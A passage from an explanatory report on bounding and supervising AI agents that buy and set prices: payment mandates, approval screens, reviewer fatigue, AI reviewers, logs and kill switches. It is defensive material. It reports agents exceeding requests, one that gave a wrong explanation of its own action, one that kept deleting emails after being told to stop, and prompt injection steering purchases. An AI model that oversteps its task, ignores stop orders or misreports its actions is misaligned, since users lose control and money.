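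The separation catches false invoices and goods that never arrived, but it is much less effective against bad purchases. If the agent orders 4,320 surplus cases and the supplier delivers and invoices them correctly, the order, receipt and invoice match, and the program pays.

### Payment mandates

All these limits are internal to one company, so a seller cannot see whether a buyer's agent is staying within its limits. A signed *mandate* lets the seller check what a person has authorised the agent to do. Google announced the best-known system of mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025.

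The first version of AP2 included an intent mandate, which the early documentation describes as the conditions under which an agent may buy for a user who isn't present, and a cart mandate, which covered a specific basket. Version 0.2 replaced these with a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Either can be *open*, which sets conditions, or *closed*, which covers one finished purchase. The old intent mandate corresponds roughly to the open form, and the old cart mandate to a closed checkout mandate.

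Suppose a hospital wants its agent to buy up to 20 cases of gloves at no more than $62 each by Friday. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and AP2's accompanying guide, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent repeats the task to the hospital's purchasing manager, who approves it on a *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved. The manager confirms by fingerprint or a similar method.
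2. The manager's approval produces signed open mandates. A digital signature is a code that no longer matches if someone alters the text. The mandates also contain the agent's own public key, so that other agents cannot use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent picks a distributor and assembles a basket. The distributor returns a signed statement of the goods and the price.
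4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket. They include a *hash* of the distributor's statement, a short code computed from its text, which ties the mandates to that exact basket.
5. The company that holds the hospital's payment details checks the payment mandate against the manager's conditions, and the distributor checks the checkout mandate. Both must use deterministic code for this.
6. The distributor and its payment processor issue signed receipts. With the mandates, these form an audit trail for any later dispute.

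If the manager is present at the end, they see the finished basket and sign for it directly, without open mandates.

The design takes the final check away from the buyer's agent. If a prompt injection causes the agent to order 200 cases, the distributor's software will reject the order because it breaks the 20-case condition. One safeguard against duplicate purchases is weaker because it relies on the agent to follow a rule. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one, but the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A payment company would be wise to record which mandates the agent has already used.

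A valid mandate is evidence that someone authorised a purchase within certain conditions, but not that the purchase was wise. The hospital may already have a full stockroom, another supplier may have charged $55, or a prompt injection may have steered the agent's choice before anyone signed.

A mandate also does not protect the distributor from its own agent. A price of $5 is below the hospital's maximum of $62, so every check succeeds. The distributor's system has also signed the basket, which under AP2 signals that the distributor will fulfil the order. The distributor could still argue that the price was an obvious mistake, but it would struggle to deny accepting the order.

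AP2 is still at an early stage. The vendor Eco says version 0.2.0 came out in April 2026, and the documentation still described version 0.2 in August. Eco also says that sixty organisations endorsed the protocol at launch and that AP2 doesn't move money itself. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, and two of the alliance's working groups are continuing the work. In July 2026, Lumar, a company that checks websites' readiness for agents, listed adoption as "early pilots" with a flat trend on its page *AP2*. For now, most companies that let agents buy things will have to rely on their own limits and those of their card provider.

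### Official guidance in 2026

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched an early, detailed government guide to agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the first of the framework's four parts covers assessing and bounding the risks. An update on 20 May 2026 added case studies and new recommended practices on agents that work together, agents from outside suppliers and people's tendency to trust automated output too readily.

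Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers companies that buy an agent as well as those that build one. If the glove distributor traded in Singapore, it could not leave responsibility for its agent's limits to the vendor.

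The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026, mainly for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents. According to an opinion article in Eurasia Review, they define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight, without direction from an operator or attacker. The deletion at PocketOS resembles such an incident, but the $5 price does not, because the agent stayed within its permissions and followed the markup rule. A company that watched only for breaches would therefore miss the $5 price.

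Eurasia Review illustrates the distinction with a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place orders. If the agent's login can place orders anyway, the restriction holds only as long as the model obeys it. A login that cannot place orders enforces the restriction whatever the model does.

The Five Eyes governments (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have also issued guidance on adopting agents carefully. Darktrace, a security vendor, concludes from this guidance and NIST's forthcoming AI profile that companies need several layers of defence and cannot rely on hardening the model or filtering prompts.

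Little evidence yet shows how much any of this guidance reduces losses. The consortium complains in its briefing that two widely used frameworks, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, cover committees and documentation but omit technical controls such as checking the values in a tool call. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory that contributed to the briefing, told Help Net Security that no large long-term study has compared incident rates under technically specific frameworks with those under broader ones.

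### What tight limits cost

Denying an agent write access would prevent every loss described in this section, but it would also remove whatever value the agent had. Milder restrictions can also remove much of that value. For example, the approval guard that Waghmare and Sufi examined would have interrupted most harmless runs. But Alibaba's pricing agent increased sales within fixed bounds, so limits need not reduce an agent's value much if they allow its ordinary decisions.

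A limit can also cause a loss by blocking a correct price change. Suppose the supplier really does raise the cost of a case from $48 to $64. The agent correctly calculates a new price of $80, but the 15% limit blocks the 33% increase. The shop goes on selling at $60 and loses $4 a case, or $160 an hour, until someone approves the change. The distributor could allow larger increases than decreases, because customers can ignore a price that is too high. If nobody bought, the shop would lose $480 an hour in profit, compared with $1,720 an hour in cash if it sold cases at $5.

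The stop after 20 cases is more expensive than it looks. If the new price is correct and nobody is there to check it, sales stop after half an hour and the shop misses 220 sales over the rest of the six hours. At $12 profit each, that is $2,640. If the price is $5, the stop saves $10,320 − $860 = $9,460. It pays for itself only if the probability *p* that a new price is wrong satisfies

*p* > 2,640 / (2,640 + 9,460) ≈ 22%

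An agent that got more than a fifth of its prices this badly wrong should not be setting prices. If someone checks within ten minutes of the stop, halting sales at a correct price costs only about $80 in missed sales, and the threshold falls to about 0.8%, or one price in 120. Instead of stopping sales after 20 cases, the distributor's software could also return to the last approved price, so the shop would stay open overnight.

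Limits can also overlap. If the 15% limit is measured against an approved price of $60, the agent can't publish a price below $51. That is still above the real cost, so the stop has few large losses left to prevent. The stop would be more useful during a planned sale, when the distributor has to loosen the 15% limit to allow bigger discounts.

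## Review: approving, monitoring and stopping transactions

A hard limit can hold back a $5 price for a case of gloves, but someone still has to decide whether the supplier has cut its costs. With a retrieval assistant, this review needs no planning, because the clerk sees the price before using it. A transactional agent's price can reach customers before anyone at the company has seen it. The distributor therefore has to decide who will review the agent's work, when, and what they can do about it.

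### Four forms of review

The strictest form of review is an *approval gate* on every action, where the action waits until a person or another designated reviewer allows it. Approval by exception applies the gate only to unusual actions, such as price changes above 15%. Under sampling, every action goes ahead and someone checks a random selection afterwards. In live monitoring, a person or program watches transactions as they happen and can stop them.

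| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | What it catches | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Each proposed change, one at a time | Errors that are visible in a single change, if the reviewer is alert | None if the reviewer rejects the change |
| Approval by exception | Only the changes that break a rule | Large errors of a kind the rule's author expected | None for changes the reviewer rejects, no limit for those the rule misses |
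| Sampling afterwards | A random selection of completed changes | Errors that affect many products | Until the next sample, often a day |
| Live monitoring | Sales, margins and order rates | Errors that disturb those figures | The delay before an alert plus the time someone takes to respond |

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guide, describes a similar range, from a person approving every action to a person observing and perhaps auditing the work later. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, but accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent actions is impractical at scale.

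Sampling usually finds widespread errors but often misses isolated ones. If the distributor checks 5% of the previous day's price changes each morning, the gloves have a 5% chance of being in the sample. If the supplier changed the units for ten products, the chance of catching at least one is 40% (1 − 0.95^10), and with 300 products, catching at least one is almost certain. By the time of the check, the $5 price may have been live for a day, at a cost of $41,280.

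Live monitoring can shorten that window to minutes if it tracks the right figure. An alert for unusual sales volume would go off if the $5 price raised orders to 400 an hour, but not if they stayed at 40. An alert for sales at a loss would go off when the first case sold, provided it took the cost from a paid invoice rather than the supplier's feed.

### How much work review creates

Suppose the distributor's agent makes 1,000 price changes a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each. That takes

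1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds ≈ 8.3 hours

which is more than a full day's work for one employee. If only changes above 15% need approval, and these are 2% of the total, the reviewer has 20 changes to check and finishes in ten minutes.

Thirty seconds per approval is a reasonable assumption. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the median decision on an agent's request took 16 seconds when the screen showed only a short description, and 33 to 39 seconds when it showed the relevant evidence. At those speeds, 1,000 approvals would take 4.5 to 10.7 hours.

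The ten-minute scheme misses every error below 15%, including many small errors in the same direction. Suppose the agent uses an outdated exchange rate and sets the other 980 prices 2% too low. If each product brings in $500 a day, the distributor loses

980 × $500 × 2% = $9,800 a day

That is almost as much as the six-hour loss on the gloves, and nobody receives an alert. Requiring approval for every change would probably not help much either, because a 2% cut looks harmless on its own.

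A daily count of price rises and cuts would take almost no effort and would reveal the problem. If rises and cuts were equally likely and independent, 980 changes would usually include between 460 and 520 cuts. A day with 900 cuts would need explaining. The cuts may be justified, because a fall in the price of rubber could make dozens of products cheaper at once, so the reviewer can use the count only to decide when to investigate.

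### How much review agents receive in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy examined 998,481 tool calls. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because Anthropic's researchers checked some of the Claude model's labels by hand and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. A trading company most needs to know whether anyone checked the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls, and it can't learn that from an average over all calls.

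People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. However, even a very simple task, such as ordering 20,000 cases of gloves, can carry a large financial risk.

Anthropic also tracked users of Claude Code, its programming agent, across sessions. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

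That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught a dangerous action. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more guidance.

The study covers a single provider, and nearly half of the calls in its main sample came from software engineering, where supervision is unusually easy. A programmer can test the agent's code before releasing it and undo a bad edit, but someone who interrupts a purchasing agent a minute after it has sent an order has to ask the supplier to cancel. Anthropic argues that governments should not require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial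 interest in that conclusion, but experiments on human reviewers largely support it.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

People who answer many approval requests tend to pay less attention to each one, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. A related problem, *automation bias*, is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment on approvals. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one of its approval requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

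A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each price change reaches the fiftieth after 25 minutes. If there are 1,000 changes to approve, 95% come after that point, whereas a reviewer with 20 changes a day never reaches it. Requiring approval only for exceptions may therefore catch more of the large errors than requiring it for every change.

The testers had less reason to be careful than the distributor's staff would have, because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic also published the results to justify making an AI reviewer the default. In ordinary use, however, its customers approve 97% of these requests, which is consistent with people approving them without much thought. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People may have more opinions about plans than about commands, but the distributor could use this difference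 by having a manager approve the day's pricing rules instead of each price.

People also approve actions that merely seem helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. About a third of them let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, less than 8 seconds each.

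Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". When they later had to decide on the unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation, and a few of the unrequested actions were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, deciding in advance takes a rule such as "never sell below the last paid invoice", because "ask me about large price cuts" only postpones the decision.

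More careful reviewers can still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the agents did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but in only 35 did the checks produce evidence that could expose the defect. In one task, the agent's code for a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. Someone reviewing the glove price who confirms that $5 is 25% above $4 has made a similarly useless check.

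A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that immediately followed an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly alertness fades.

Experts working in their own field can do better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected their own error after good advice in 29. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must have been higher than 7%. Their first estimate may have given them something to compare the advice with. For its 20 large changes a day, the distributor could similarly ask the reviewer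 to write down an expected price before seeing the agent's.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. An approval screen on which "approve" takes one click and "reject" opens a form will therefore encourage approvals.

### What an approval screen must show

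*AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Matt Smith, who works for an investment firm, received 72 eggs he had not asked for. His AI agent had put four cartons of 18 in an online grocery basket, and Smith had checked out without noticing. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of Smith's shopping list, but Smith replied that eggs were not on the list.

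The story comes from a screenshot that Smith posted on X. If it is accurate, a human approved the purchase at the last possible moment, but nobody compared the basket with the list. A checkout page makes that comparison hard because it shows what the agent chose but not what the shopper requested. A page that showed both side by side could have marked the eggs as an addition.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much such information helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests involving email, documents and procurement. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

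| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, plus a statement of their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

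The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence for showing more facts than for any particular way of arranging them. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally see. People who expect trouble look harder, so reviewers could miss a larger share of unsafe requests at work.

Hossain and colleagues designed the last screen around four rules. The screen repeats the user's original instruction word for word, shows the exact action that will run, shows the combined consequence of that action and the earlier steps, and links each claim to the evidence. A bare request about the gloves might read "set price: 5". With a screen that followed the rules, a reviewer could reject the change in a few seconds, because it would show the instruction to charge cost plus 25%, a price drop from $60 to $5, a last paid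 invoice of $48 and a loss of $43 on every case, with a link to the supplier's feed.

The combined consequence matters because steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the agent requests approval to cut the price of the gloves by 15%, to $51, and a reviewer agrees because the price is still above cost. An hour later it requests approval to send regular customers a 10% voucher, which also looks reasonable. With both changes, those customers would pay $45.90, less than the $48 the distributor pays for the gloves. The second request has to show the effect of the first for the reviewer to notice the loss.

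Most current products show much less than this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial use are a single-line raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a request that did not explain the command's effects. These programs were written mainly for developers, and business software can more easily show the effect of a price change in dollars.

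### Reviewers that are also AI

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined five commercial agents, found that users who tire of approving everything often have only one alternative, an AI reviewer they have little control over. Fatigue doesn't affect an AI reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers, the AI reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers stopped only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%.

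Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer is a separate model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of these cases, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would mean four blocked changes a day for an agent making 1,000 price changes daily. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

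This design would probably let the $5 price through. The reviewer checks whether the user authorised an action, and the distributor had told its agent to charge 25% more than the supplier's listed cost. To catch the error, an AI reviewer would need to check something else, such as whether the price makes commercial sense, and use a source of information other than the feed.

Asking the agent to check its own work is weaker still. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn in the conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. Presenting the same action in a new conversation avoided the bias, and developers can easily make this change.

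A new conversation gives the reviewer no knowledge that the agent lacked, and a second agent on the same model, like Project Vend's AI "chief executive", has much the same weaknesses. A different model may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

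Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers to each of 400 questions. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that *n* such judges are worth is roughly

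*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

So agreement among all three is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, which suggests that better models alone will not solve the problem.

For the gloves, even three fully independent models would be of little use if they all read a cost of $4 from the same feed. Amazon's two-person reviews would have the same weakness. The distributor would gain more from giving one reviewer an old invoice than from adding two more reviewers.

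### What a log must show

Once someone notices the $5 price, the distributor has to find out what caused it and which other products have the same fault. The agent may be unable to help. Smith's agent said it could find no note of why it had chosen four cartons of eggs, then gave a wrong explanation.

Software outside the agent should therefore record each transaction as it happens, in a place where the agent cannot edit the record. For the gloves, the log would need to contain the cost of 4, the time and source of that figure, the markup rule, the version of the model and its instructions, the exact tool call, and the prices before and after. If a person approved the change, the log should also show what was on the screen and how long the decision took. The distributor could then search for every other price based on the same feed, and would have evidence for a claim against the supplier.

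A log can also help check the reviewers. IMDA recommends monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. Someone who approves 200 changes in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each and has probably not read them. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean the agent is nearly always right or the reviewer has stopped paying attention. The distributor could find out by occasionally inserting wrong prices, which the software would never publish, and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

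### Who can stop trading at night

Telling an agent to stop does not reliably stop it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. In the interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several of an agent's requests and then watching it try another approach. A stop control should cancel the agent's login, so that stopping it does not depend on the model following instructions.

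However, cancelling the login would leave the $5 price on the website, and the shop would keep selling at a loss even without the agent. The distributor needs separate controls to restore the last approved prices, stop accepting orders and hold goods in the warehouse. The person on duty must know which to use first.

Financial regulators have required such arrangements for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. The trader in charge must monitor the trading in real time, as must someone from a risk function who does not report to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Firms must also test their out-of-hours contact procedures, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. The regulation also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel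 all unexecuted orders immediately.

A glove distributor has no such legal duty and doesn't need alerts within five seconds, but the same division of responsibilities would suit it well. Staff at Knight Capital generally did not read their systems' warning emails, so the distributor's alerts should ring a named person's telephone, with a second person as backup. That person should be allowed to close the whole shop without first finding a manager, because an unnecessary closure costs $480 an hour in lost profit, while the $5 price costs $1,720 an hour.

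Suppose nobody is at work for eight hours each night. If a $5 price went unnoticed for that long, the distributor would lose $13,760, compared with about $290 if someone on call corrected it within ten minutes. Paying an employee $50 a night to be on call would break even if it prevented one such loss about every 270 nights.

A company too small for that could stop its agent from changing prices outside working hours. This costs little for gloves, whose supply price rarely changes overnight, but more for goods such as airline tickets. The agent should also make its last price change of the day at least an hour before closing, so that staff are still there to see the first orders at the new price.
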